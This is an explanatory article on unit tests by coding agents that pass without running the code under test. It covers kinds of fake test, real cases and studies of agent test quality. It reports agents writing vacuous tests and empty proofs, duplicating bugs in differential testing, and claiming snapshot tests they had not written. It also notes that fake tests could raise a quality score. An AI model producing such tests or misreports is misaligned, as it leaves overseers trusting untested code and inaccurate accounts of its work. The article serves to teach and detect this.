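# Unit tests by coding agents that never run the code, and how to detect them

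## What a unit test does and how one can pass without running the code

A unit test is a short piece of code that checks another piece of code. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes unit testing as testing the smallest parts of a system that can be tested independently, such as functions, methods or classes. Programmers write unit tests to catch mistakes early and to learn when a later change breaks something that used to work. Many now have the tests written by a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits a code base and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done. Some of the tests that agents write are fake, meaning that they pass without executing the code under test. The code under test is the function or module whose behaviour the test is meant to check.

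### From collection to pass or fail

Take a function `late_fee(days)`, in a file `fees.py`, that returns the charge on an overdue library book at 50 cents a day. A test for it can be very short:

```python
def test_late_fee():
    assert late_fee(3) == 150
```

A separate program, the test runner, finds and executes functions like this one. A common runner for Python is pytest. According to *Good Integration Practices* in its documentation, pytest searches the project's directories for files whose names start with `test_` or end with `_test.py`, and collects the functions in them whose names start with `test`. Then it calls them. The function above calls `late_fee` with the input 3 and compares the result with 150. If the two differ, the `assert` statement raises an exception and the runner records a failure. If the function finishes without an exception, the runner records a pass.

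The test runner passes any test that finishes without raising an exception, even one with an empty body. It does not record which function a test is meant to check.

pytest's *Anatomy of a test* divides a test into four steps: arrange (prepare whatever the test needs), act (usually a call to the code under test), assert (look at the result) and cleanup. It puts the core of the test in the act and the assertion. Researchers tend to cut the thing in two instead. In the terms that Chu and colleagues use, a test has a prefix, which sets up the inputs and makes the call, and an oracle, which decides whether the observed result is right. The oracle is usually an assertion. In a test of `max(a, b)` the prefix supplies two numbers and calls the function, and the oracle checks what comes back.

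When all the tests have run, the runner prints a summary and returns an exit code, a number that other programs can use to check the result. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, 0 means the tests passed, 1 means some failed, and 5 means the runner collected no tests.

### What a coding agent gets back

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* describes coding agents as editing code, using tools and validating candidate fixes over many rounds, often writing tests as they work. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how these rounds work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A harness, the software around the model, sends the model a prompt. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs any such command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The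 loop ends when the model outputs a message instead of a tool call.

*The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026) lists what goes back into the conversation after a model runs a command such as a test suite: the command's two streams of text output (ordinary output and error messages) and its exit code. For a failing test, this output is useful because pytest prints the line that failed and the values that did not match. For a passing test, pytest prints only a dot and a count, so a pass from a fake test looks exactly like a pass from a real one. "1 passed" does not show which lines of `fees.py` ran, or whether any did. The model could run other commands to find out, but the loop does not require it to.

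### The four conditions for catching a fault

The software-testing literature has a standard account of what has to happen before a test catches a mistake, and it puts the difference between a fake test and a merely poor one in a definite place. It begins by splitting up the word "bug". Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of course slides based on Ammann and Offutt's textbook *Introduction to Software Testing*, defines a fault as a static defect in the source code. An error is the wrong internal state that results when the defect executes. A failure is wrong behaviour that shows on the outside. For a test to catch a fault, all of these must hold:

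1. Reachability: the test executes the faulty line.
2. Infection: executing that line puts the program into a wrong state.
3. Propagation: the wrong state carries through to the program's output or final state.
4. Revealability: the oracle looks at some part of the output or final state that is wrong.

*An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests* (Baral and Offutt, 2019) traces the first three to the 1980s. The fourth came later, because assertions in automated tests did not always check the outputs that were incorrect.

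Praphamontripong's example is a Java function, `numZero`, that should count the zeros in an array but starts its loop at position 1 instead of 0. Every call executes the faulty line and starts the loop in the wrong place, so any test that calls the function meets the first two conditions. Given the array [4, 6, 0], the function still returns the right answer, 1, because the element it skipped was not a zero. Given [0, 4, 6], it returns 0 instead of 1, and a test that compares the result with 1 fails. A test that only checked that the result was not negative would pass on the same input, so it would not meet the fourth condition. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) classes both kinds of undeserved pass as "strong" coincidental correctness, because the test passed even though the state went wrong.

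A fake test of `numZero` fails the first condition. It never calls the function, so no fault in the function can produce a wrong state or output during the test, whatever the input. A weak test executes the code under test but checks little or nothing about the result, so it fails a later condition, most often the fourth.

Baral and Offutt call a test blind when the program produces wrong output but the test's assertions don't check the part that is wrong. In their example, the last name in "Anita Borg" is misspelled. An assertion on the full name catches the error, but an assertion on only the first name passes. To find blind tests, they replaced each test's oracle with one that checked everything the program printed, and ran both versions on code with known faults. If the original passed and the replacement failed, the original was blind. A better oracle can fix a weak test of this kind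 because the wrong output is there to check, but it can't fix a fake test, which never gets any output from the code under test.

Tests can also be more or less weak, whereas under this definition a test is either fake or not. *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017) compared twelve oracles, or ways of checking results. Oracles that only watched for runtime exceptions were not effective at revealing failures. Those that checked part of the program's state revealed nearly as many failures as those that checked all of it, so a narrow assertion is not necessarily a bad one.

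Barr, Harman and colleagues draw much the same line in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, starting from a definition of testing. They define a test as a sequence of stimuli, which are things done to the system, and observations of how it responds. A practical test sequence must contain at least one stimulus and, somewhere after it, at least one observation. They write this as *w = T s T r T*, where *s* is a stimulus, *r* is an observation and each *T* is any further activity, possibly none. A fake test ends with an assertion, but nothing before the assertion stimulates the code under test, so the assertion does not check a response from that code.

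In *The Rise of "Test Theater"*, Houston (2025) complains of a familiar kind of bad test, where an AI assistant reads a function and writes a test confirming that it does what it already does. If `late_fee` wrongly returned 100 for three days, such a test would assert 100. The test is not fake, because it runs the code, checks the result closely and would catch a later change to that result, but its expected value would be wrong here. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct behaviour, so an oracle copied from faulty code is unsound.

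Two common measurements relate to the four conditions. Coverage is the share of the code's lines or branches that run during the tests, so it bears only on the first condition. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to the code and counts how many of the changed versions, called mutants, make at least one test fail. Each mutant contains a planted fault, so a test has to meet all four conditions to catch it by running the code. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works out the first three for individual mutants. In a routine that searches an array, for example, a test reaches the altered line only if the array is neither null nor empty. The two measurements can differ widely, as tianpan.co's *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* (2026) illustrates with a suite that has 100% coverage but a mutation score of 4%,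 and so would miss almost every bug.

### Kinds of fake test

There are several ways to write a test that never runs the code. The first four examples below show only the test body.

A source-text test reads the source file as text and asserts that some string or pattern occurs in it:

```python
source = open("fees.py").read()
assert "days * 50" in source
```

Another kind copies the logic into the test and then tests the copy:

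```python
fee = lambda days: days * 50
assert fee(3) == 150
```

*Your AI Agent Is Lying About Test Coverage*, a blog post by the testing-tool vendor HelpMeTest, gives a JavaScript example of a test meant to check how a page component displays a daily goal. The test's first line defines a formatting function, and its last line asserts that this function turns 3 and 5 into "3 / 5". According to a comment between those lines, the component uses the same function. The test never runs the component, so it would still pass if the component called a different formatter or passed the arguments in the wrong order.

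Mocks make a third kind possible. A mock is a stand-in object that replaces a real component during a test and returns values the test has set. It has ordinary uses: Chu and colleagues mention a function that makes a network call, where a mock can imitate the network session while the function itself runs for real. The test becomes fake when the mock replaces the very function the test is about:

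```python
with patch("fees.late_fee", return_value=150):
    assert fees.late_fee(3) == 150
```

Inside the `with` block, the name `fees.late_fee` refers to the mock, so the assertion compares 150 with the 150 supplied on the line above. This test is easy to misread because its second line looks just like a real call.

A test can also assert something about constants, which is true before any code runs:

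```python
expected = 150
assert expected == 3 * 50
```

Finally, a perfectly good test may never execute. The runner may have an instruction to skip it:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fix later")
def test_late_fee(): assert late_fee(3) == 150
```

Or its name may not match the pattern by which the runner collects tests:

```python
def check_late_fee():
    assert late_fee(3) == 150
```

Strictly speaking, a skipped or misnamed test doesn't pass, but the run as a whole does, and the exit code reflects only the run. Pytest's summary lists a skipped test as skipped but omits a misnamed one. Pytest returns exit code 5 only when it finds no tests at all, so one misnamed function among twenty correctly named ones does not change the exit code from 0.

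A closely related kind of test, the "rotten green" test, passes although its assertions never execute. *RTj* (2019), a paper named after a tool that searches Java projects for such tests, counts tests that always hit an early `return` as rotten green. Such a test is fake if the `return` comes before the call to the code under test, and weak if it comes between the call and the assertions. The paper's example from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, is weak because it calls the code under test but its assertions are inside an `if` whose condition is always false.

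### What a fake test still depends on

Fake tests differ in what can make them fail. A source-text test checks the text of `fees.py` without executing any of it. Editing the file can make the test fail even if the edit, such as renaming `days`, doesn't change the fees.

The copied-logic, constant, skipped and misnamed tests don't depend on anything in `fees.py`, so no change to the body of `late_fee` will make them fail. (Deleting `fees.py` might still break them if the test file imports it at the top, but the error would come from the import, not the assertion.) A test that mocks its own target doesn't depend on the body of `late_fee` either, but it does depend on the function's name, because Python's `patch` raises an error if `fees` contains nothing called `late_fee`.

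The difference matters for any detector that alters the code and checks whether a test fails. If the detector deletes the line that computes the fee, the source-text test fails just as a real test would, while the constant test passes. If it keeps that line but makes the function return a wrong number before reaching it, only the real test fails.

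## How tests that read source text work and what they miss

A source-text test depends on the wording of the file it reads, so unlike a test of constants it can fail, and now and then it fails for a good reason. A function with slightly more in it than 50 cents a day makes it easier to see when. From here on, `late_fee` takes two arguments, the number of days a payment is late and the balance owed. It returns 5% of the balance when the payment is more than 30 days late, and otherwise 0:

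```python
def late_fee(days, balance):
    if days > 30:
        return balance * 0.05
    return 0
```

The function has four statements, counting the `def` line.

### Two tests of the same function

Here is a source-text test for it:

```python
import re
from pathlib import Path

def test_late_fee_source():
    source = Path("fees.py").read_text()
    assert re.search(r"days\s*>\s*30", source)
    assert "0.05" in source
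```

`read_text()` returns all of `fees.py` as one long string. The first assertion uses a regular expression to search that string for the comparison, and `\s*` in the pattern matches any amount of white space. The second assertion looks for the characters "0.05". The string contains both, so the test passes. Python never compiles `fees.py`, so the test would still pass if someone deleted the closing bracket after `balance` and left a file that can't run.

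A behavioural test calls the function and compares what comes back with what the rule requires:

```python
from fees import late_fee

def test_late_fee_behaviour():
    assert late_fee(31, 200) == 10.0
    assert late_fee(30, 200) == 0
```

Five percent of 200 is 10. The inputs 31 and 30 lie on either side of the limit, so the test also fails if somebody writes `>=` instead of `>`.

Now suppose someone switches the fee off while debugging something else, and forgets to switch it back on:

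```python
def late_fee(days, balance):
    return 0
    if days > 30:
        return balance * 0.05
    return 0
```

`late_fee` now always returns 0. The old lines are still in the file, but they come after a `return` and never run. Both searches still find them, so the source-text test passes. The behavioural test fails at its first assertion because `late_fee(31, 200)` returns 0.

Or suppose someone mistakes 0.05 for a percentage and divides the result by 100. The fee on a balance of 200 drops from 10.0 to 0.1. The edit adds characters to the line without changing the two strings that the source-text test searches for, so the test passes again.

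A test that reads source text can also fail when the code is correct. If a programmer renames `days` to `days_late` throughout the function, `late_fee(31, 200)` still returns 10.0, but the test's pattern no longer matches the source. The programmer then has to work out that the function is fine and edit the test to fit the new name.

The table gives the outcome for these changes and a few others.

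| Change to `fees.py` | Fault? | `late_fee(31, 200)` | Source-text test | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return 0` inserted as the first line of the body | yes | 0 | passes | fails |
| result divided by 100 | yes | 0.1 | passes | fails |
| the two original `return` lines swapped | yes | 0 | passes | fails |
| `days > 300` | yes | 0 | passes | fails |
| `days >= 30` | yes | 10.0 | fails | fails |
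| `return 10.0` in place of the calculation | yes | 10.0 | fails | passes |
| `days` renamed `days_late` | no | 10.0 | fails | passes |
| `30 < days` | no | 10.0 | fails | passes |
| 0.05 moved to a settings file and imported | no | 10.0 | fails | passes |

The behavioural test is incomplete too, because code that charges a fixed fee of 10.0 passes it. Adding a check that `late_fee(31, 400)` returns 20.0 would catch this. The source-text test fails on the fixed fee only because the characters "0.05" are no longer in the source. It fails for the same reason when someone moves the rate to a settings file.

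The test misses faults and raises false alarms because the same string can occur in programs that do different things, and different strings can express the same calculation. A better pattern helps a little. Ending it with `\b`, which marks the edge of a word, would catch `days > 300` without adding false alarms. Most other fixes do add them. A pattern that required the line to end right after `return balance * 0.05` would catch the division by 100, but it would also fail if someone added a comment at the end of the line or wrote `0.05 * balance`. The strictest test would contain a complete copy of the function and fail on every edit to it, good or bad. Even that test would pass if `late_fee` had been wrong from the start, or if a line further down the file redefined it.

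### The same test in other forms

Python can fetch the text of a single function, so the test doesn't need to open a file:

```python
source = inspect.getsource(fees.late_fee)
assert "0.05" in source
```

This version has to import `fees`, which executes the file's top level, including the `def` line, but not the body of `late_fee`. It is less likely than a test that reads the whole file to pass because of a "0.05" in some other function. It still passes if "0.05" appears only in a comment inside `late_fee`, because `getsource` returns comments too.

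In JavaScript the usual ingredients are `readFileSync`, which reads a file, and `toContain`, an assertion from the Jest testing library:

```javascript
const source = readFileSync("fees.js", "utf8");
expect(source).toContain("0.05");
```

The second line would look the same in a good test that checked text the program had produced, so a reader has to look back at where `source` got its value to recognise the test as fake.

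A more elaborate version parses the file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and searches the tree:

```python
tree = ast.parse(Path("fees.py").read_text())
constants = [n.value for n in ast.walk(tree)
             if isinstance(n, ast.Constant)]
assert 0.05 in constants
```

Parsing the source into a syntax tree avoids several errors of plain text search. The tree leaves out comments, 0.055 no longer matches 0.05, and a missing bracket makes `ast.parse` raise an error. But the test still doesn't run the code. It passes on a function with an early `return 0` or a mistaken division by 100, because both are valid code and the constant 0.05 is still in the tree.

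(A call to `ast.parse` doesn't make a test fake by itself. The programmer Armin, in *Astra for Coding*, describes leaving GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to work for about 35 hours without oversight on a modified version of Python. One of the tests it wrote parses a snippet in the new syntax, turns the tree back into text, parses that text and checks that the two trees agree. There the parser is the code under test and the snippet is its input.)

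Shell scripts need only one line:

```sh
grep -q '0\.05' fees.py
```

`grep -q` searches a file for a pattern, prints nothing, and exits with code 0 if it finds a match. Any test harness that relies on exit codes will count the match as a pass.

Finally, a source-text test may import the function without calling it:

```python
from fees import late_fee

def test_late_fee():
    assert callable(late_fee)
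    assert "0.05" in Path("fees.py").read_text()
```

The import makes the test fail if `fees.py` has a syntax error or no longer defines `late_fee`. `callable` then confirms that the name refers to something Python can call, which is true of any function. The main effect is on the reader, who sees the right import and the function's name in an assertion, and may well think the test runs the function.

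### Cases on record

The clearest accounts of tests that read source text in real projects involve tests with no known author. Other tests certainly came from a coding agent, but they are similar tests and not quite of this kind.

The fullest account is *Testing*, a chapter of the documentation for Aveloxis, a Go program that collects data about software repositories into a PostgreSQL database. *Testing* calls source-text tests "source-contract" tests and shows how to write them with Go's `os.ReadFile` and `strings.Contains`. One of Aveloxis' source-contract tests missed a bug that reached production. Version 0.21.0 included a backfill, a query that fills in values for rows already in the database. The query selected the latest `created_at` from a table of scan records, but that table has no such column and stores its dates in `data_collection_date`. The test passed because the file `migrate.go`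 contained the text `MAX(created_at)`. In production, the migration stopped with a PostgreSQL error that the column `created_at` did not exist.

Any run of the query against the real tables would have exposed this fault. The test missed it because whoever wrote the query and the test had the same mistaken belief about the table, so comparing the two could not reveal the mistake.

The project requires contributors to write a failing test before the code, and the chapter presents this discipline as the protection against bugs like the backfill. Watching the test fail would not have caught this bug, because a search for `MAX(created_at)` fails until someone writes the query and then passes, whether or not the column exists. The useful part is a later step, which calls for integration tests against a real PostgreSQL database whenever a change touches the database. The chapter now asks anyone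 who writes a source-contract test for a query that names another table's column to add an integration test that runs the migration on a fresh database.

Aveloxis also has a documented false alarm. A test in version 0.22.0 looked for a piece of code with particular spacing. Then `gofmt`, the standard Go formatting tool, realigned the code without changing the program's behavior, and someone had to rewrite the test to ignore white space.

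The chapter's model example, a test named `TestRunMigrationsAddsOnUpdateCascadeToAllCntrbIDFKs`, has a weakness that the chapter doesn't mention. Foreign keys are columns that refer to rows in another table, and the setting `ON UPDATE CASCADE` makes the database pass a changed key on to the rows that refer to it. According to the test's failure message, every foreign key of a certain kind must have this setting. But the test only checks that the words "ON UPDATE CASCADE" occur somewhere in `migrate.go`. It would pass even if the migration applied the setting to only one key, or if the words appeared only in a comment.

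The project has since worked to make its text searches more accurate. Its tests had accumulated about 40 helpers for reading files and five incompatible ways of extracting a function's body, some of which could include text from beyond the function's end. For new tests, version 0.27.118 replaced these with one shared set of tools that find where a function ends, strip comments and normalize white space. In the late-fee example, these tools would handle a "0.05" in a comment and a change of spacing, but they would not catch the early `return 0`.

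Aveloxis prefers tests that run the code wherever somebody can write one, but permits source-contract tests for some purposes. These include stopping a later clean-up from undoing a deliberate design choice, and checking part of a query when running it would need an elaborate database set-up. The chapter also recommends them for confirming that one function calls another, and says that such a test proves the call happens. That is too strong, for the same reason as with `late_fee`. If somebody put a `return` above the call, the text would still be there but the call would never happen. According to Aveloxis' *Code conventions*, the project's licence check fails if any Go file lacks two particular lines at the top. Reading the source is enough for that check, because the requirement is about the text.

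An audit in July 2026 found that the project had shipped two other bugs like the backfill's, this time with tests that do run the code. In one, the code encoded package identifiers in a non-standard way, and its tests expected that encoding. In the other, the rules for licence information in Python packages had changed, but all the mock data in the tests predated the change. The chapter now requires every expected value to come from a source other than the code under test, such as a published specification or a calculation by hand. The 10.0 in the behavioural test of `late_fee` meets this requirement, because anyone can work out 5% of 200 without opening `fees.py`.

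The documentation doesn't record whether an agent or a person wrote these tests, or what instruction, if any, led to the one that missed the wrong column. Agents have probably worked on the project, though. An earlier edition of Aveloxis' *Testing* asks contributors to cite the relevant section of CLAUDE.md in their failure messages, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its standing instructions from a file of that name.

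A test file on Glama for the Python package `objection_mcp` is a borderline case. It tests a Python function that loads a JavaScript script. (The file calls the script an "agent", but it is unrelated to coding agents.) One test loads the script and asserts that its text contains the names of four functions it should offer to other programs, including `memoryRead` and `androidSslpinningDisable`.

Whether the test is fake depends on what it is meant to test. It is a real but not very demanding test of the loader, since it runs the loader and would fail if the loader returned an empty string. For the script's four functions, it is only a source-text test, because it never calls them and any of them could crash at its first line without affecting the result. Its name, `test_agent_has_expected_functions`, suggests that it is meant to test the functions.

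The last test in the same file is easier to classify. According to its description, it checks that the loader raises an error when the script is missing. But the test defines its own function, which searches for a nonexistent file and raises `FileNotFoundError`, then calls that function and confirms that the error appears. The real loader's handling of a missing file never runs, so this is the copied-logic kind of fake test. Another test in the file does check the real loader, confirming that it loads the script once and then reuses it. Nothing in the file identifies its author, the request that led to it or anyone who noticed the problem.

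*The Test Theater Epidemic* describes tests that search a program's output instead of its source. Its author is ostensibly an agent, CodePrism AI Developer, whose byline says "AI Software Engineer" and lists a company as sponsor. The first-person account tells how a project came to have more than 900 passing tests that mostly checked nothing. The project provides code-analysis tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. A typical test, written in Rust, ran one of the tools and asserted that the output contained the word "success". Another counted how often "tool called" appeared in the output and compared the count with 5.

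Tests like these are weak but not fake, because they do run the tool. If the tool crashed before printing anything, the assertion about "success" would fail, while a source-text test would still pass. But the assertion would also pass if the tool printed "success" followed by nonsense, much as a test that only checked for a number would pass if `late_fee` returned 0.1. The problem came to light during the project's attempt to adopt the official Rust software kit for MCP, when the server stopped working but every test still passed.

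The author then wrote a script to find assertions that only search for a string. Its first run reported 10 serious issues, 47 moderate ones and "zero real functional tests". These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, because 57 issues among more than 900 tests do not show that most of the tests checked nothing, unless each issue covers many tests. The post is also written for effect, as part of a series of AI "confessions". It is better evidence of what such tests look like than of how many the project had.

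Agents certainly wrote the tests and proofs in an experiment that Luu published in September 2026. He had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write a Rust implementation of Zstd, a data compression format. He tried many different instructions and ran the task 160 times with each. One instruction was to use Verus, a tool that can prove that code matches a specification. The agents used it to prove general facts related to Zstd rather than anything about their code, and often the fact was empty. One proof assumed that three numbers were each greater than zero and no greater than a limit called `window`, then concluded the same thing about the same numbers in a different order.

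That proof is valid regardless of what the compression code does, just as `assert expected == 3 * 50` holds regardless of what `late_fee` does, so Verus accepts it. In a log of successful proofs, it would look the same as a proof about the real program.

Another instruction was to use differential testing, which means giving several implementations the same inputs and comparing the results. None of the 160 runs produced two full implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, Luu found that the agents had written the same thing twice, including the bug. The two versions agreed for the same reason that the Aveloxis query agreed with its test.

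He also relays an example from another programmer, Jamie Brandon, who asked agents using a variety of models to write snapshot tests for one project. Snapshot tests compare a program's output with a stored copy of the correct output. The agents wrote ordinary unit tests but reported that they had written snapshot tests. Someone had to open the test file to discover that the description was wrong, though the tests themselves may have run the code.

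## How often coding agents write tests that check little or nothing

There is no known figure for how often coding agents write source-text tests. The closest studies counted things that are easier to detect across thousands of projects, such as test files, assertions and mocks, and none separated fake tests from real ones. Their figures for tests with weak or missing checks range from about 6% to more than 90%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

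### Whether agents include tests at all

Most of the data comes from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The study checked whether each of the 33,596 AIDev pull requests to fairly popular projects added or modified a test file. The share with test changes rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

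Part of that rise comes from a change in which agents were active. All 412 pull requests in January came from Devin, and even in July only 34% of Devin's pull requests touched a test file. By then Codex accounted for 9,089 of about 13,100 pull requests, and 58% of Codex's touched a test file. Some of the rise also came from growth within agents, since Codex's rate had been 31% in May.

Haque and colleagues did not compare agents with humans, but two other studies did, and both found that agents' changes included test code more often. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Test files appeared in 23% of the agents' commits and 13% of the others. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java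 projects. For changes of the same size in a typical project, they estimated that 55.0% of pull requests with agent involvement changed test code, against 45.8% of those without.

That gap almost vanished (60.1% against 59.4%) when Milanese and colleagues pooled all the projects. Agents did more of their work in projects where changes come with tests less often, which hid the difference. The same imbalance could distort any comparison that mixes projects, including several below.

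A source-text test adds as much to these figures as a real one, because all three studies only asked whether test code had changed.

### What the assertions check

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined what agents had put in the test files of the same 33,596 pull requests. They combined each pull request's changes to a test file into one patch, which gave them 86,156 patches. They searched each patch's added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing tools, then sorted the patches into eight categories. The examples here apply their definitions to `late_fee`.

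| What the patch contains | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | weak | `late_fee(31, 200)` |
| Only checks that a value exists | weak | `assert late_fee(31, 200) is not None` |
| Only true-or-false checks, with no value compared | weak | `assert late_fee(31, 200)` |
| Only checks on calls to a mock | weak | `logger.assert_called_once()` |
| Only comparisons with a stored snapshot | weak | `assert late_fee(31, 200) == snapshot` |
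| A comparison of values | strong | `assert late_fee(31, 200) == 10.0` |
| A check for an error, a type or containment | strong | `assert isinstance(late_fee(31, 200), float)` |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | strong | the two lines above together |

Banik and colleagues rated 80.2% of the patches weak. Another 11.3% compared values, 5.7% had more than one kind of strong check, and the remaining 2.8% checked errors, types or containment. Counting snapshots and mock checks as strong changed the weak share by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the weak patches had no assertions or only checked that something existed or was true.

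This figure is based only on the lines each patch changes, so it doesn't mean that 80% of agents' tests are weak. If an agent renames `fees.py` to `charges.py` and corrects the import in the test file, the patch adds one line with no assertion and counts as weak, however good the tests in that file are. Banik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report new test files separately, because there the patch contains the whole file. The share of new test files with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Even these figures may be a little low, because a file of helper functions in a `tests` directory counts as a test file. Codex made 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure largely reflects one product.

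The sorting was reasonably reliable. Two authors independently labelled 384 patches and reached a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic classifier matched the human labels on 86.7% of the sample. But the study had no comparison group of patches written by people, so it can't show whether those would have scored better.

Strong checks were less common in patches for new features (18.2%) than in those for bug fixes (25.6%) or those where testing was the task (24.9%). Maintainers often accepted work with weak tests, merging 72.6% of pull requests whose tests were all weak. They merged 59.7% of those with more than one kind of strong check, but these were much larger changes. After adjusting for size, agent, type of task and other factors, Banik and colleagues found that the odds of merging were 1.28 times higher for pull requests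 with more than one kind of strong check.

The ratings also ignore whether a test runs the code, which is a more serious limitation for fake tests. `assert "0.05" in source` would count as strong because it is a containment check. Fake tests that copy the formula, compare constants or mock `late_fee` itself would also count as strong, because they all compare values. But `assert late_fee(31, 200) is not None`, which runs the function, counts as weak. An agent could therefore improve its score by replacing weak tests with fake ones.

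The 2.8% is not a ceiling, because it can leave out tests that only check source text. A file made up entirely of containment checks on source text would fall in that group, but one comparison of values elsewhere in the patch would move it to another category. A test built on `re.search` might also be counted as a true-or-false check.

#### A kinder result from the same dataset

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev. It analysed 179,732 Python test files by agents and 24,941 by people, without running them, and rated 85.37% of the assertions in the agents' tests as strong, compared with 88.1% in the people's.

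The results are less contradictory than they look. Jhanglani and colleagues report the share of assertions that are strong, so a test with no assertions doesn't lower the score. They also classify assertions more leniently, counting `assertTrue` as strong if its argument contains a comparison or a function call. Under that rule, `assertTrue(late_fee(31, 200))` is strong even though any fee other than zero would pass, and so is `assertTrue("0.05" in source)`.

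People's small lead depends on how one counts the assertions that the classifier could not place, which made up 11.58% of the agents' assertions but only 1.46% of people's. If the strong, weak and unplaced shares add up to 100%, about 3% of the agents' assertions were weak, compared with about 10% of people's. Agents would then be ahead in having fewer weak assertions, unless many of their unplaced ones are also weak.

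A blog summary of the study, also called *Beyond Test Presence*, attributes the unplaced assertions to non-standard or misspelt names such as `assertEquel`, and warns that a test runner may silently ignore them. This seems unlikely to explain many passing tests, because Python raises an error when a test calls a method its class doesn't have, and the test would fail. Project-specific helper functions are a more likely explanation.

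The study's figures may also leave out Python's plain `assert`, the usual way to write a check in pytest. Jhanglani and colleagues describe searching for calls such as `assertEquals`, and `assert` is a statement rather than a call, so their search would miss it unless they handled it separately.

The agents did better than people on edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as zero or an empty list. The average variety of edge cases per file was 0.62 for agents and 0.32 for people, and tests of missing values appeared at rates of 13.4% and 8.3%. I would not rely heavily on the size of that gap, because the method looks at the arguments of every function call in a test, including assertions. It would count the zero in `assertEqual(late_fee(30, 200), 0)` as a zero input, even though it is the expected answer.

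Jhanglani and colleagues also recorded calls to `open()`, the closest any of this data comes to measuring source-text tests. They treated these calls as a sign that a test might be flaky, meaning that it passes on some runs and fails on others. According to the blog summary, the rates were 4.4% for agents and 3.5% for people. Some source-text tests call `open()`, but so do many real tests, and source-text tests that use `read_text()` or `inspect.getsource` don't call it directly. At most, the two rates hint that file reading is not far more common in agents' tests than in people's.

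#### Java tests with and without an oracle

The lowest figure comes from Milanese and colleagues, who looked at individual test methods added in pull requests. They counted a test as having an oracle if its own body contained an assertion or a check on a mock, or if it declared that it expected an error. About 130,000 tests came from agent-supported pull requests, and 6.4% of them had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of about 267,000 tests in other pull requests. Agents still did better when the researchers compared tests of the same length within the same project.

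Some of that lead may come from coding style, because people's tests call helper methods a little more often and Milanese and colleagues did not count assertions inside helpers. The standard is also low, since a test that only checks that a value exists still counts. Among tests with at least one assertion, agents' tests averaged 2.39 assertions and people's averaged 2.36.

They also checked how often edits to existing tests removed the oracle altogether. This happened in only 0.79% of the tests that agent-supported pull requests modified and 0.49% of those that other pull requests modified. The removals were concentrated in a few projects, and in some cases the assertions may just have moved into a helper. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken existing tests more often than people do.

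A source-text test would pass this check too, because it contains an assertion. Milanese and colleagues used a tool to identify which production classes (classes in the program itself, not its tests) each test targets, but they reported those results only for tests where the tool found at least one such class. A source-text test calls no production code, so it would probably have been left out of those results.

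#### The highest figures

*VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial rather than a study of collected pull requests. The researchers asked three coding tools, Kiro, Antigravity and Cursor, to write unit tests for 15 student projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. All three tools used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers also tested without a coding tool. They prompted the tools to pay attention to correctness, edge cases and failures, and to avoid unnecessary mocking.

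The three other systems then reviewed each set of tests. They reported weak assertions in 62.4% of Kiro's test files, 81.8% of the bare model's, 92.3% of Antigravity's and 93.1% of Cursor's.

These are percentages of files, and a file can hold dozens of tests, so one weak assertion among twenty good ones is enough to put a file in the 93%. Kiro wrote 2,502 tests in 182 files, and the reviewers reported 10.5 weak assertions for every ten files, or about 8 per 100 tests. The same calculation gives about 7 for the bare model, 10 for Cursor and 22 for Antigravity. The reviewers also gave assertion strength respectable average scores, between 3.36 and 4.37 out of 5.

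The reviews may be unreliable because every reviewer ran on the same model as the systems under review, and no human checked the ratings. Reviewers also reported that 36% to 76% of files had errors that would stop tests from running, although the tools had run their tests while writing them. Either the tools left many broken tests in place or the reviewers were often wrong.

One example that doesn't depend on the ratings is a test for a travel application, meant to confirm that approving a nonexistent item causes an error. The test called the approval code inside a `try` block and put its only assertion in the `catch` block, which runs only if an error occurs. If the application wrongly approved the item, no assertion would run and the test would pass. The test is weak rather than fake, because it does call the approval code.

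### Mocks

A test that mocks the function it is supposed to check never runs that function, so a high rate of mocking might be a warning sign. Hora and Robbes found that 36% of agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits that touched tests. They identified mocks by searching the code for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check, 94 of 100 flagged commits did add mocks.

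Most of this difference disappears within projects. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median rates were 27% for agents and 24% for others, and the researchers called the effect negligible. In 179 projects with more agent activity, the rates were 36% and 28%, which they called a small effect. They did not adjust for commit size, and larger commits have more chances to include a mock.

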